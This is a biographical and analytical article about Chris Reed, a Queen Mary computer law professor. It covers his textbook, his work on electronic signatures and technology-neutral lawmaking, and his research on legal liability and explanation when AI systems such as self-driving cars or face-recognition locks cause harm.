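# Chris Reed: computer law scholar at Queen Mary University of London

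## Who is Chris Reed, and what has he done at Queen Mary?

Chris Reed is Professor of Electronic Commerce Law at Queen Mary University of London, where he has taught since 1987. His field is computer law, which deals with the legal problems of making, buying, using and misusing computers, software and networks. He edited *Computer Law*, a textbook that ran to seven editions between 1990 and 2011, and has written books on lawmaking for the internet. Since 2016 he has also published on artificial intelligence, including who should be responsible for the harm it causes. Another Chris Reed, at the University of Dundee, works on argumentation and AI, so the two are easy to mix up when searching for papers.

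Computer law includes parts of many older branches of law. A firm whose new payroll system fails has a contract dispute, a programmer whose code a rival copies has a copyright claim, and someone who breaks into a network commits a crime. David Bainbridge (1997), in *Reed C: Computer Law*, a review of Reed's textbook, distinguished the new law that computers had forced lawmakers to create from the existing law they had adapted. The new law included data protection, which controls what organisations may do with information about people, and special rights in the design of semiconductor chips. Copyright and the law of evidence already existed but needed substantial change.

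Reed has a BA from Keele University and an LLM (a master's degree in law) from the University of London, according to his Queen Mary staff profile, *Professor Chris Reed, BA (Keele), LLM (London)*. He joined Queen Mary's Centre for Commercial Law Studies (CCLS) in 1987. By March 1999 he was the centre's Deputy Director, head of its Information Technology Law Unit and Reader in Information Technology Law (a rank just below professor), according to the author's note to his *Internet Contracting* (1999). He was also a consultant to the City of London law firm Arnheim, Tite & Lewis. He became Director of CCLS in 2000 and was Academic Dean of the Faculty of Law and Social Sciences from 2004 to 2009.

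Reed appears to still be in his post in late 2026. Informa Connect, a training company, lists him as a Queen Mary professor and a trainer on *Chris Reed*, its page for a course with start dates in September 2026 and January 2027. His Queen Mary staff profile also showed his name and title in August 2026, but that is weak evidence on its own because the newest event on the profile dates from 2022.

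### The Centre for Commercial Law Studies

CCLS is Queen Mary's postgraduate centre for business law, covering banking, trade, intellectual property, arbitration, tax and, through Reed's unit, information technology. Roy Goode founded it in 1980 so that practising commercial lawyers and academics could exchange ideas. In Queen Mary's anniversary interview, *Celebrating 40 Years of CCLS*, Goode recalled that the law faculty had feared a drain on its resources but agreed when he explained that he meant the centre to finance itself. Private money was therefore important from the start, and it later paid for chairs, including one in information technology law.

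In Queen Mary University of London's *Interview with Professor Chris Reed* (2020), Reed recalled that in 1987 the centre had about 120 students and ten or so academic staff, and occupied a corner of the law building at Mile End in east London. Its finances were separate from the rest of the college's, so it could take up opportunities without asking anyone's approval, and Reed called it almost a "pirate" operation. Goode, its founder, similarly recalled that the department must have looked "decidedly anarchic" to the college.

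The centre outgrew that arrangement. By the time Reed became Director, he said, CCLS had 90% of Queen Mary's taught postgraduate students and 90% of its investments, and it had to become a regular department. He was recalling both figures as a former director at a birthday celebration, so they are probably rough. His main project as Director was to move the centre from Mile End to Charterhouse Square, on the edge of the City, to be near the lawyers and regulators it worked with. Reed named the day of that move as his proudest at CCLS, but he credited the support staff, who had planned everything before he called a meeting about it and left him to keep out of their way and fetch coffee. The centre has since moved again, to Lincoln's Inn Fields.

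Reed estimated that the centre had grown to "maybe ten times" its 1987 size. Queen Mary University of London's *About the Centre for Commercial Law Studies (CCLS)* lists about 1,000 taught postgraduates, 100 doctoral students and over 50 full-time academics, which puts the growth closer to eight times for taught students and five times for staff. Some of the demand came from interest in the internet. In 2001 so many students signed up for the Internet Law module that CCLS hired the City Temple, a church on Holborn Viaduct. Reed gave the first lecture there while the vicar ran the sound system from the back. The topic was online pornography, and Reed realised only an hour or so beforehand that it would be difficult to discuss in a church. He says he has never chosen his words in a lecture so carefully.

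CCLS also received a grant from Microsoft to study the law of cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing power over the internet. Since 2010, Reed has written about who owns information held in cloud services and how consumer protection law applies to them. He teaches part of the online course that the centre's Cloud Legal Project launched in 2022.

### Public roles

Reed held most of his public appointments in the three years before he became Director. From 1997 to 2000 he was joint chairman of the Society for Computers and Law, a charity that lawyers had set up in the 1970s to bring computers into legal practice. By 1997 its members were at least as interested in the law about computers. In *Re-structuring SCL*, Reed and Irving (1999) proposed a structure that reflected both interests, with one section for technology in law firms, another for technology law, and working parties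 open to any member. John Irving was the joint chairman for technology, and Reed was evidently the one for law.

*Achievement and Promise*, the March 2000 report by the outgoing chairman of the Society for Computers and Law, is unsigned, but its author calls Irving his co-chairman, so it must be Reed's. Its main news was a plan to put all the law of the United Kingdom online for free. The society had pledged £20,000 to a pilot, and the professional bodies of barristers and solicitors, several law faculties and some large firms had promised more money. Reed gave most of the credit to the vice-chairman, Laurie West-Knights. He also reported that a fifth of the society's 2,638 paid-up members had joined in the past year, yet the total had not risen.

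In 1997 and 1998 Reed was specialist adviser to the House of Lords Select Committee on Science and Technology for an inquiry called *Digital Images as Evidence*. The members, led by Lord Craig of Radley, wanted to know whether courts could trust digital photographs and video. When the Lords debated the report, Lord Craig said that a digital file copies perfectly, so there may be no original to produce (Hansard, 1998). A red-light camera, for instance, passes its picture to a computer and then records over its own memory. A digital file is also easy to alter without visible trace. A court needs an audit trail, a record of what has happened to the image between its capture and the trial.

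The committee reported in February 1998, after little more than three months' work. The Independent's *Courts to accept digital evidence* (1998) reported that the committee had expected digital images to cause problems in court but found that they did not. It still asked for better ways to authenticate them. The members were more worried about how well people understood the technology. Some organisations kept paper records because they feared a court would reject anything else, while others trusted convincing images too much. The committee also wanted tighter control of closed-circuit television cameras in public places and of the sale of footage to broadcasters.

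Ministers accepted most of the recommendations, but they insisted that someone should keep the first digital file and declined to pay for a national study of whether the cameras were worth their cost. By December, according to a written answer in Hansard (1998), the Home Secretary had set up a working group to take the recommendations forward. It is hard to tell how much of the report is Reed's thinking, because an adviser guides a committee but the members decide, and Lord Craig thanked Reed for "many contributions" without listing them. Lord Craig did anticipate Reed's later work when he spoke of how hard it was to draft a data protection law in words that did not tie it to a particular technology.

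Reed's other two roles were international. In April 1998 he was one of the experts at a hearing in Copenhagen on digital signatures, which use cryptography to show who adopted an electronic document and that nobody has changed it since. They are one kind of electronic signature, a term that also covers a name typed at the end of an email. The Danish government ran the hearing with the European Commission, and CORDIS's *European hearing on digital signatures and encryption* lists eight sessions, including ones on legal recognition and liability. The Commission then cited the hearing as one of its sources when it proposed a directive on electronic signatures. This is evidence that the hearing had influence, but only indirect evidence that Reed did. His profile claims more broadly that research he took part in led to the EU directives on electronic signatures and electronic commerce.

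He also represented the UK government at the Hague Conference on Private International Law, an intergovernmental body that tries to unify the rules on which country's courts should hear a cross-border dispute and which country's law they should apply. Both questions arise when someone buys online from a seller in another country.

### The textbook *Computer Law*

Blackstone Press published the first edition of Reed's *Computer Law* in 1990, when few law departments taught the subject and, by Bainbridge's account, very few textbooks suited undergraduates. The 279-page book was billed as clear to readers who were not lawyers. Blackstone also published the third edition in 1996. By the fifth edition (2003), the book had moved to Oxford University Press and Reed had a co-editor, John Angel, who ran the online service of the law firm Clifford Chance and was a visiting fellow in Reed's unit. The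 two also edited the sixth edition (2007). Reed was sole editor of the seventh (2011), which had grown to 800 pages.

The chapter headings show fairly well how the subject changed over those two decades. The sixth and seventh editions have the same twelve chapters.

| Subject | First edition, 1990 | Third edition, 1996 | Sixth and seventh editions, 2007 and 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Hardware; software | Hardware; software | System supply; mass market online and technology contracting; outsourcing and services |
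| Liability | Liability for computer software | Liability for information technology | No separate chapter |
| Online trade | None | Electronic data interchange | Electronic commerce; online intermediaries |
| Intellectual property | Copyright; patents; design right and chips | Copyright; patents; chips | Copyright; patents; databases; online trade marks and domain names |
| Information | Confidential information; data protection | Confidential information; data protection | Privacy and data protection; access to electronic information |
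| Crime and proof | Computer crime; evidence | Computer crime; evidence | Computer crime and information misuse |
| Other | Expert systems; European Community law | European Community law | None |

In 1990 the typical client was a business that needed to buy a computer and run programs on it. By 2007 four of the twelve chapters dealt with trade over the internet, including one on intermediaries, the companies that carry or host what other people post. The chapter on chips was gone by then. The chapter on expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists and were a prominent commercial form of AI in the 1980s, had been dropped much earlier. No chapter title in the last two editions mentions AI, and Reed published his writing on it elsewhere.

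The publisher's account of the subject also became bolder. In describing *Computer Law* (2007), it said that early computer law had only applied existing principles to new facts, but that computing had since produced problems those principles could not resolve. The table partly supports this. The 2007 book covers domain names, which had no counterpart in the 1990 book, but it still opens with contracts for the supply of systems.

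Reed's own chapters changed in the same way. In the third edition he wrote the introduction, the chapter on hardware contracts and the one on electronic data interchange, in which firms' computers exchange orders and invoices in a fixed format. He also wrote the chapter on chips with Hart. Bainbridge credits him with four chapters of his own and names other authors for all the rest except the one on liability, so that must be his too. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Publications*, he wrote on electronic commerce and, with A. Welterveden, again on liability in 2003, and on database protection with Angel in 2007. So Reed was writing about who pays when software fails at least twenty years before his first paper on liability for machine learning.

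Bainbridge's review of the third edition is the fullest assessment of the book. He thought it comprehensive and well written, and was struck that eleven authors had produced so little overlap and no obvious contradictions. He wrote that the editor had "acquitted himself well". But he complained that the book left out the internet, apart from two pages by Christopher Millard on copyright. Reed had explained in the introduction that commercial use of the internet was too new for the book to discuss. Bainbridge called the omission a "gaping void" in a computer law book of 1996 and pointed to cases already decided on copyright, defamation and pornography.

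Reed's excuse covered only commercial use, but much of the litigation Bainbridge had in mind need not have involved trade. Even for commercial use, the excuse is weak. Bainbridge noted that the other authors had given opinions in earlier editions on law that no court had settled. A textbook is most useful where the law is unsettled. Reed himself was lecturing on the future of internet contracts by October 1998.

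Bainbridge also had smaller objections. He thought recent cases called for a rethink, but most chapters were only updated. Graham Smith's chapter on software contracts gave little space to two important decisions on defective software, which were oddly covered at more length in Reed's chapter on hardware. Bainbridge also thought the book was written too much from a lawyer's perspective and too little from the computer industry's, so he expected students and some lawyers to buy it, but few computer professionals. He wanted a major revision by the fourth edition.

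Later reviews were kinder, but they come from the publisher's selection. In the most informative one, published in the *Computer and Telecommunications Law Review*, Michael Wixen found the book readable and less centred on the United Kingdom than many of its rivals.

No eighth edition seems to exist. Queen Mary's list of Reed's publications has nothing under the title after 2011, and a bookseller's record from June 2026 lists the seventh as the newest. The seventh edition's chapter on data protection therefore predates the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018.

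## What did electronic commerce teach him about making law for new technology?

Reed came to think that much technology law fails because lawmakers describe a technology, or the business around it, instead of saying how they want people to behave. He reached this view over about twelve years, starting with electronic signatures, where he found that old English law already worked fairly well, and ending with a general account of why people online obey some laws and ignore others.

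### Can someone sign an email?

Suppose an Act makes a promise binding only if the person making it has signed a written document. A businesswoman emails a supplier a promise to pay a customer's debt and types her name at the end. Later she refuses to pay and says she never signed anything.

Reed (2000), in *What is a Signature?*, traced how English courts had moved from judging signatures by their form to judging them by their function. A judge who cared about form would ask whether a typed name in an email was, or closely resembled, an accepted kind of signature, while one who cared about function would ask whether it did what a signature is supposed to do. Earlier judges had accepted initials, crosses and rubber stamps one at a time, often without giving reasons. The Court of Appeal gave a reason in *Goodman v J Eban Ltd*, where a client had refused to pay a solicitor's bill that bore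 only a rubber stamp of the firm's name. The majority held that the stamp was enough because the solicitor had used it to authenticate the bill as his own.

Reed concluded from such cases that a signature must give evidence of who signed, that this person meant to sign, and that he or she adopted the contents of the document. The typed name alone is weak evidence of identity, since anyone could have typed it, but the supplier can bring other evidence, as he would if the businesswoman disputed her handwriting. Intention can be harder to show. In *Selby v Selby* a mother had ended a letter "believe me the most affectionate of mothers". Those words identified her, but the court held that she had not signed. The businesswoman typed her name after the promise, which suggests that she meant to sign and adopted what she had written. Reed (2007), in *The Law of Unintended Consequences*, warned that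 a UK court would still need convincing on both points.

So she has probably signed, but the Act also required a written document. The Interpretation Act 1978 defines writing as words in a visible form, and a stored email is a pattern of magnetic or electrical states. Reed thought that counting this as writing would stretch the definition. On his reading in 2000, the businesswoman might therefore have escaped even though she had signed. He wanted ministers to use new powers under the Electronic Communications Act 2000 to amend the old statutes, and expected this to take a long time.

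Reed was less patient with the idea that a signature must leave a physical mark. In one old case a man altered his will, and he and his witnesses traced over their original signatures with a dry pen. They all plainly meant to sign, but the court refused to accept the tracing as a signature, apparently because the pen left no ink. Reed argued that courts should drop any such requirement for electronic documents.

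A cryptographic signature would have given the supplier stronger evidence. The signer's software applies a secret key, a very large number, to the document, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key. A business called a certification authority checks the signer's passport or other papers and vouches that the key is hers. Reed thought such signatures were far harder to forge than handwritten ones, but he compared them to rubber stamps because anyone with access to the signer's computer or smart card could apply one.

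### The EU directives

The EU's directive on electronic signatures, published in January 2000, created two levels of signature. Courts could not reject a basic electronic signature solely because it was electronic or lacked a certificate. An advanced signature that met a list of technical conditions had the same standing as a handwritten one. The UK's Act of 2000 only made electronic signatures admissible as evidence. Reed argued that this was enough to satisfy the directive, because English law gave handwritten signatures no special presumption of validity either. That is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the same article, where he says that courts normally presume that someone who signs by hand intended to sign.

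Queen Mary University of London says that research involving Reed led to this directive and the one on electronic commerce, but it does not name the research. It cannot have been *What is a Signature?*, which appeared in October 2000, after the signature directive. The Copenhagen hearing was early enough to influence the signature directive, as it took place a month before the European Commission published its proposal in May 1998. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal in which law scholars review recent work, also credits Reed with years of helping to draft and criticise European internet law. So it is reasonable to believe that he contributed to the signature directive. It is much less clear that his research led to it, and the evidence that his research led to the electronic commerce directive is weaker still, because the hearing was about signatures.

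If he did help, he was not pleased with the result. By 2007, Reed could see little or no use of electronic signatures outside closed groups, such as the staff of one company, and no sign of their use across EU borders.

### What does technology neutrality mean?

Technology neutrality is the principle that a law should not favour one technology over another that does the same job. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, Reed (2007) objected that the principle's supporters used the term in different senses, and questioned whether it achieved what legislators wanted.

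The official documents that Reed collected in *The Law of Unintended Consequences* support his argument. In 1997 the US government wanted rules that neither required nor assumed a particular technology and would not hinder future ones. An EU advisory committee wanted as few new service-specific rules as possible. The European Commission wanted laws to set objectives and leave the choice of technology open, but it also said that identical services should face the same rules however they reached the customer. These aims can conflict. A law that treated broadcast and internet television identically would meet the Commission's aim of equal treatment, but it would not meet the US aim if its drafters had assumed that every channel needs a transmitter.

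In 2010 Reed distinguished the wording of a rule from the aim behind it, according to Jotwell. He used "technology indifference" for wording that applies equally well to any technology. A legislator may also have the broader aim of not discriminating between technologies, including future ones. The Data Protection Directive of 1995, the forerunner of the General Data Protection Regulation, is a good example of technology-indifferent wording. It covered the processing of personal data "by automatic means", which includes punched-card machines as well as computers. Germany's signature law of 1997, by contrast, mandated particular technologies.

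Holly Towle, an American lawyer, doubted that the signature directive was neutral. She reported a concern that it would not recognise signatures made without certificates, such as some based on biometrics (measurements of the body or of how a person writes). Reed replied that a certification authority could vouch for a biometric signature, and that the directive also denied full status to a cryptographic signature with no certificate. His reply answers the charge that the directive favoured cryptography, but it implies that the directive favoured people who paid someone to certify them.

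*On technology neutral policies for e–identity*, a paper on UK identity policy, raises a deeper objection, that legal neutrality in general fails to deal with technology that changes abruptly. One of its examples is zero-knowledge systems, which let people prove a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else about themselves. The signature directive, for instance, named no technology, but it required an advanced signature to be capable of identifying the signer, so a system designed to keep people anonymous could never qualify.

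### Rules built around one business

Reed judged the EU's main technology directives largely neutral, although he accepted that its more detailed legislation often was not. The main directives had still aged badly, which he attributed to an assumption in each one about how people would organise the activity. He called this assumption an embedded business model.

Data protection law began in the early 1970s, when an organisation typically had one computer that only a few technicians were allowed near. Reed himself studied programming at Keele in 1975 on the computer science department's main machine, which had 8Kb of memory and could not be networked. The 1995 directive still assumed that an organisation decides what data to collect and its staff carry out the decision. By 2007 a lecturer could start a database of students' progress without telling anyone. Read strictly, the directive made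 almost every academic a "controller", with a duty to notify the authorities and inform the students. Organisations coped by notifying such broad categories of data that the public learned almost nothing from the notifications.

The Databases Directive of 1996 went wrong in a different way. It protected databases whose makers had invested substantially in "obtaining, verification or presentation" of the contents. When the British Horseracing Board sued the bookmaker William Hill for copying its racing data, the European Court of Justice held that money spent on creating data did not count as money spent on obtaining it. The Board had created nearly all its data, so it lost. The drafters had unintentionally written a law for firms that collect other people's information. Reed thought the Board would have won if the directive had required investment in "making" a database. He may be too confident,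 since a court could still have distinguished between making a database and creating the facts in it.

When the EU made its rules for electronic money, it expected people to carry digital cash on a card, and it barred issuers from most other business. Mobile phone companies then began to let customers spend prepaid credit on other things. Authorisation as issuers would have required them to stop providing phone services. The UK's Financial Services Authority tried to apply the rules to them in 2003 but backed down after the companies defied it.

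Reed's American example is less convincing. The Communications Decency Act 1996 made it an offence to let indecent material reach minors, and it protected internet providers from being treated as publishers when they filtered content. The Supreme Court struck down the offences because they infringed free speech, but the protection survived. Other courts read it as a broad immunity from civil claims, so providers had little reason to police content. Reed blamed this on a false analogy between providers and publishers. But the free speech ruling seems at least as important, because it left in place an immunity that Congress had meant to balance the offences.

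American lawyers, including Amelia Boss, had already warned against deliberately favouring one business model. Reed added that lawmakers usually do so without noticing. He advised them to write down the model they had in mind, compare it with current and predicted uses of the technology, and distrust analogies with older industries. They should then regulate what people do, whatever kind of institution does it. For instance, the signature directive made certification authorities liable for negligent errors in certificates, but employers and trade associations often ended up checking who the signers were. A law that made whoever did the checking liable for negligence would have covered them too.

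He also considered waiting until a business model had settled. In 2007 he called this "masterly inactivity", a phrase he traced to British policy towards Afghanistan in the nineteenth century and later used about AI. His example of success was the American decision in 1996 not to regulate electronic money until it mattered more. He admitted that lawmakers could seldom wait long, and the EU had acted early partly because its members were passing incompatible laws.

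### Should the same rules apply online and offline?

A popular answer to these difficulties is that whatever is legal offline should be legal online. In his 2010 article *Online and Offline Equivalence*, Reed treated this idea of equivalence as a separate question from neutrality. According to Jotwell, lawmakers first use equivalence to choose the legal principle, then use neutrality to choose the rule that carries it out.

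Reed preferred functional equivalence, which means getting the same result online and offline, with different rules if necessary. He did not want lawmakers simply to copy the offline rule, because early attempts to treat internet providers like newspapers had made the providers responsible for material they had never seen. Often the neatest approach is to rewrite the offline rule so that it covers online conduct too. He cited the Fraud Act 2006, in which Parliament made the offence depend only on what the fraudster intended, because an online fraudster rarely knows what is in the victim's mind. The Terrorism Act 2006 was easier to draft because the offence of disseminating terrorist publications was new, so Parliament could cover paper and electronic copies from the start.

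The hard part is deciding what an online activity is equivalent to. A search engine resembles a public utility, a newspaper and a copying machine, and the law treats each differently. The reviewer in Jotwell suggested avoiding the problem by regulating functions regardless of who performs them, and said Reed had not mentioned that approach. Reed had come close to it in 2007, when he advised lawmakers to regulate behaviour directly.

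Her main objection was about copyright. Reed had written that there were "no major theoretical obstacles" to equivalent copyright rules and had blamed international treaties for the lack of progress. She replied that equivalence, by his own criteria, needs a balance of interests offline that the law can reproduce online, and that easy copying and anonymity had destroyed that balance. In a comment on the review, Reed called this "entirely justified". He said he should have written that a neutral copyright law would be fairly easy to draft if the interested parties agreed on what it should provide, but that they did not agree. This is a large concession, because it means equivalence can help lawmakers extend a settled bargain to the internet but not decide what to do when the internet has upset that bargain.

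### Why precise rules make bad law

Lawmakers often respond to uncertainty by spelling everything out. Reed (2010), in *How to Make Bad Law*, argued that the certainty they gain may be illusory, and that very complex laws guide conduct poorly. In a shorter version for the Society for Computers and Law, also called *How To Make Bad Law* (2010), he counted 30 conditions in the signature directive for an advanced signature to have the same status as a handwritten one. Nearly all were supposed to be objective. Yet a firm that received such a signature would need a lawyer to identify which conditions mattered, a technical expert to assess whether the signature met them, and then the lawyer again to judge whether a court would believe the expert. Most businesses found other ways to make contracts.

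Reed measured computer law against the work of Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher who set out eight principles that a legal system must aspire to if its rules are to govern conduct. He found that much of computer law failed at least three:

- People should be able to understand the rules. By November 2009 the UK's data protection regulator listed 33 good practice notes and 19 technical guidance notes, and organisations regularly blamed data protection for refusing to do things that were perfectly lawful.
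- The rules should not contradict each other. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 required a warrant to intercept the content of a message but only a notice to obtain data about it. Online it is often hard to tell the two apart, since a web address can show both which site someone visited and what they searched for.
- The rules should not change too often. Since the Data Protection Act 1998, ministers had made 29 sets of regulations amending or supplementing it.

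Reed thinks the greater danger is that people stop thinking about what a law is for and only meet its formal requirements. Australia passed a law in 1999 to make internet providers censor content as cinemas do. Providers could escape liability by supplying customers with filtering software, so they did, and Reed noted that expert users "such as children" could easily get around it.

He redrafted the main duties of data protection law in three clauses to show that there was an alternative. The first forbids anyone to use personal data unless they reasonably believe that the use complies with the data protection principles. The others apply similar tests to disclosing and storing data. This version is much easier to read than the directive, and it makes people think about the purpose of the law. But the three clauses don't contain the principles, and someone must still decide what is reasonable.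 A company unsure of its position would ask the regulator, and guidance notes would accumulate again.

Reed's views on financial regulation show how hard this is to avoid. In 2007 he held it up as a model, because Parliament set general principles and the regulator filled in the detail in a handbook that it updated at least monthly. In 2010 he said box-ticking was most evident in that same field. He also conceded that precision sometimes helps. American copyright law, for example, gives a website's host a detailed procedure to follow when a customer disputes a complaint. The EU's electronic commerce directive has no such procedure, so a sensible host takes the material down even if it may be lawful.

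### Why do people online obey the law?

In *Making laws for cyberspace*, Reed (2012) brought these arguments together and focused on the people who are supposed to obey the law. He argued that a state can rarely punish someone in another country for what they do online, so it has to persuade them to obey. People will mostly do so if they accept that the lawmaker has authority over them and if the law seems worth respecting. A law loses that respect if it is too complex, contradicts itself or does not match how people use the internet.

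Reed (2009) had described part of the difficulty in a blog post about a photographer whose pictures had appeared on a German website and who sued in Delaware when others copied them. The defendants argued that putting the pictures online had also published them in the United States, so he should have registered them there. The court disagreed, but an Australian court had held in a defamation case that online material is published wherever someone reads it. On that view, a person who posts a paragraph may be subject to the law of every country with an internet connection. Nobody can follow all of those laws, so people have to choose which ones to take seriously.

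Reed's examples partly support the thesis. From industry figures he estimated that about 95% of music downloads in 2008 infringed copyright, and many of those downloaders must have been within easy reach of their own courts. They ignored the law because they did not respect it or did not expect anyone to enforce it, and it is unclear from the figures which. The Australian providers had no evident respect for the censorship law, but they faced criminal penalties and complied on paper. Threats evidently work on companies with offices in the country, so Reed's account fits individuals and foreign businesses best. Aperna Sherman's review in the *Law Library Journal*, quoted by the bookseller Abbey's, called the book "thought-provoking".

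The 2012 book distinguished between a law that applies to someone and a law that has authority over them, and briefly considered what happens when several lawmakers claim authority at once. *Rethinking the Jurisprudence of Cyberspace* (2018), which Reed wrote with Andrew Murray, makes this the main problem and examines which lawmakers are legitimate online and where their authority stops. Someone in London who uses an American social network may face English law, American law and the network's own rules, which may differ on what she can post. The network can delete her post regardless of the law, but that power does not show that she ought to accept its rules. Queen Mary also lists a 2018 article called *Why judges need jurisprudence in cyberspace*, so Reed evidently thought legal philosophy mattered for deciding cases as well as for drafting statutes.

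## How did he come to AI, and who does he say should answer for its harm?

Reed came to AI through the law of cloud computing, in a research programme that Microsoft largely paid for. He holds that a person or company must answer for what a machine does, and that existing law mostly lets courts work out who. The weak point is evidence, because a court needs to know what went wrong and may not be able to get a usable explanation from an AI system. His 2021 and 2022 papers are about this problem.

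### From cloud computing to machine learning

Reed, Christopher Millard and Ian Walden started the Cloud Legal Project at CCLS in 2009. One firm's cloud service often runs on another's. Queen Mary University of London's *Cloud computing* gives the example of a Zoom meeting that may run on computers belonging to Amazon or Oracle, so a customer may not know which firm holds the data. A similar difficulty arises when one firm trains an AI model, another sells it as a service and a third relies on it.

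In 2014 the project's lawyers joined computer scientists from Cambridge in the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre, whose members stayed at their own universities. Millard led it with Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor of communications systems. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Launch of the Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre*, the centre first studied proposals for clouds confined to one country or to the EU. By September 2016 it had taken up machine learning, in which a program works out its own rules from examples, and it held a two-day symposium on the subject in Cambridge. One question in the announcement, the Centre for Science and Policy's *Microsoft Cloud Computing Research Centre Third Annual Symposium* (2016), was what issues of "liability and autonomy" arise when machines make decisions instead of people.

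That year Queen Mary published the working paper *Responsibility, Autonomy and Accountability*, by Reed, Elizabeth Kennedy and Sara Nogueira Silva, on legal liability for machine learning. Its subject is so close to the symposium's that it very probably came out of the centre's work.

Microsoft funded the centre through donations and has been the main funder of the Cloud Legal Project, which also received some past support from the European Commission. Queen Mary University of London's *Cloud Legal Project* describes the research as academically independent of its funders, and there is no evidence that Microsoft shaped the conclusions. But Microsoft sells cloud and AI services, so it has a direct interest in who pays when they fail, and the view that existing law is mostly adequate suits a supplier.

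Reed presented the project's AI research to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which, according to Queen Mary, followed the project's recommendations. Their positions on liability matched only loosely. The project's position was that existing law could deal with low-risk AI decisions, whereas the committee concluded that liability law might need reform, as New Law Journal's *How to sue a robot?* (2018) reported.

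### A person first, then liability

The 2016 paper starts from the purpose of liability law. Reed and his co-authors wrote that the law must "allocate responsibility for that causal element to some person" before determining whether that kind of responsibility makes the person liable (quoted in Padovan, Martins and Reed, 2022, *Black is the new orange*).

If a hospital's software misses a tumour, the court asks who was responsible, not whether the software is to blame. The responsible party might be the doctor who relied on the software, the hospital that bought it or the firm that wrote it. The court then asks what each of them owed the patient. The doctor may be responsible for relying on the software but not liable, if a careful doctor would have relied on it too.

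That last step assumes negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care that the law requires. Strict liability requires no proof of fault, but English law limits it to particular categories, such as keeping dangerous animals and selling defective products. Most claims about AI therefore start with negligence. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the loss.

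To decide causation, a court usually asks first whether the harm would have happened but for the breach. It then asks whether a reasonable person could have foreseen that type of harm, and whether anything broke the chain between the breach and the injury. Only the type of harm has to be foreseeable, not how severe it is, so a careless driver who knocks over someone with unusually fragile bones pays for the whole injury.

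Foreseeability is hard to apply to AI because a developer can say that nobody could have predicted what a learning system would do. Anat Lior, an American law professor whose view is close to Reed's, argues in *Addressing AI-Related Harms Through Existing Tort Doctrines* that courts should judge foreseeability at a general level, since companies know that these systems can go wrong in unexpected ways and release them anyway. Padovan and colleagues think that explainable AI (XAI), the technical methods for showing what influenced a system's output, has made foreseeable many things that used to be inexplicable. But explaining an accident afterwards does not prove that anyone could have predicted it, unless the developer could have run the same analysis beforehand.

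### The swerving car

Padovan, a computer scientist in Brazil, and Martins, a former visiting scholar at CCLS, worked through several examples with Reed under English and Brazilian law. In the first, a man coming towards a self-driving car on a two-lane road veers into its lane to see how it will react, meaning to move back quickly. The car swerves to avoid him and hits an innocent third person.

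Duty is easy to establish, because every driver owes one to other people on the road. The man breached his duty by changing lanes. Padovan and colleagues think the car did not breach its duty, as long as it had no less risky alternative. The man is liable because the injury would not have happened but for his stunt, and he could have foreseen an accident. He is still liable despite the swerve, because he forced it.

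This reasoning is sound for the man but skips a step for the car. A car cannot owe a duty, and under the 2016 paper's own approach the court would have to find a person responsible for the car. If braking would have been safer than swerving, the court would have to decide whether the manufacturer was careless in designing or testing the software, which is much harder to prove than a driver's mistake.

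Padovan and colleagues suggest that early courts might simplify the question by holding those responsible for an AI liable only if a human with the same knowledge would have been. They expect courts to demand more of AI later. Parliament has already made claims simpler for some victims of car accidents. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then pursue whoever was at fault.

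In other cases someone has to investigate. Padovan and colleagues want AI systems to carry a "scene recovery unit" that records inputs, outputs and internal states, much as a flight recorder does. Investigators would use the record to reconstruct the accident and look for the cause of each step, using XAI tools in place of a witness interview. They would still need ordinary evidence. For example, tyre marks and the state of the road might show that the oncoming driver had swerved to avoid a hole, not to provoke anyone.

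### The lock that admitted a burglar

In another example, a door lock with built-in face recognition mistakes a burglar for the owner. The burglar walks in, steals the owner's property and sets the house on fire. The owner's simplest claim is probably under Part I of the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed to comply with an EU directive. Part I makes the producer of a defective product strictly liable for certain kinds of damage.

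Padovan and colleagues conclude that an English court would not need an ex post explanation here, meaning an account after the failure of how the system made its decision. It is usually enough that the lock did not work as it should. They contrast this with Brazilian law, under which the claimant must also show that the defect caused the damage.

The contrast is wrong because section 2(1) of the Act applies where damage is "caused wholly or partly by a defect" (quoted in Soyer and Tettenborn, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*). The owner must therefore prove that the burglar got in because the lock opened for him. If the burglar climbed through a window, the lock's error is irrelevant. The court may also have to decide whether a defect in the lock caused a fire that the burglar chose to light. Padovan and colleagues partly acknowledge the point, because they say elsewhere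 that the loss must not be too remote.

They are right on the narrower point that the owner need not explain why the software confused two faces, but the reason may still come up. A product is defective under the Act if it is less safe than people generally are entitled to expect, and nobody can expect face recognition never to fail. A lock that admits one stranger in a million may not be defective, while one that opens for a photograph probably is. The producer also has a defence if the technology of the time could not have revealed the defect. Both sides may therefore want to know why the lock failed, and Padovan and colleagues accept that a producer could sometimes use that explanation to avoid liability.

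### Can a machine explain a crash?

When a doctor gets a diagnosis wrong, a court wants to know what information she considered, what she ignored and how she reached her conclusion. In *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency*, Reed, Grieman and Early (2021) asked whether an AI system's decisions could be explained in a similar way. They called an account of a machine's decision an "Asimov explanation" if it was told as a human story of reasons and motives. Isaac Asimov explained robots this way in his stories of the 1940s, and Reed and his co-authors think such fiction has led lawmakers to expect explanations that engineers cannot provide.

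They call a system a black box if the person who needs the explanation cannot understand how it works. A system can therefore be a black box to a judge but not to the engineer who built it. XAI tools help a little. Some highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the output, and others change an input slightly to see whether the output changes, but neither kind produces a story that includes motives.

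The paper's main example is an invented collision, loosely based on one in Arizona in 2018, when an Uber test car hit a pedestrian whom its software never correctly identified. In the invented version, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian who has stepped into the road. The car's laser sensor first provides an outline, from which the software puts the probability that the object is a plastic bag blowing in the wind at 0.82. The car does not slow down. Sonar data about the object's shape take longer to process. With these data, the software puts the probability of a person at 0.91 and the car brakes, but too late. According to an explainable AI (XAI) model of the system, sonar has a weight of 0.6 in the decision to brake and the laser 0.4. The model also suggests that braking began 0.27 seconds after the laser data began to indicate a person and the first significant sonar data arrived.

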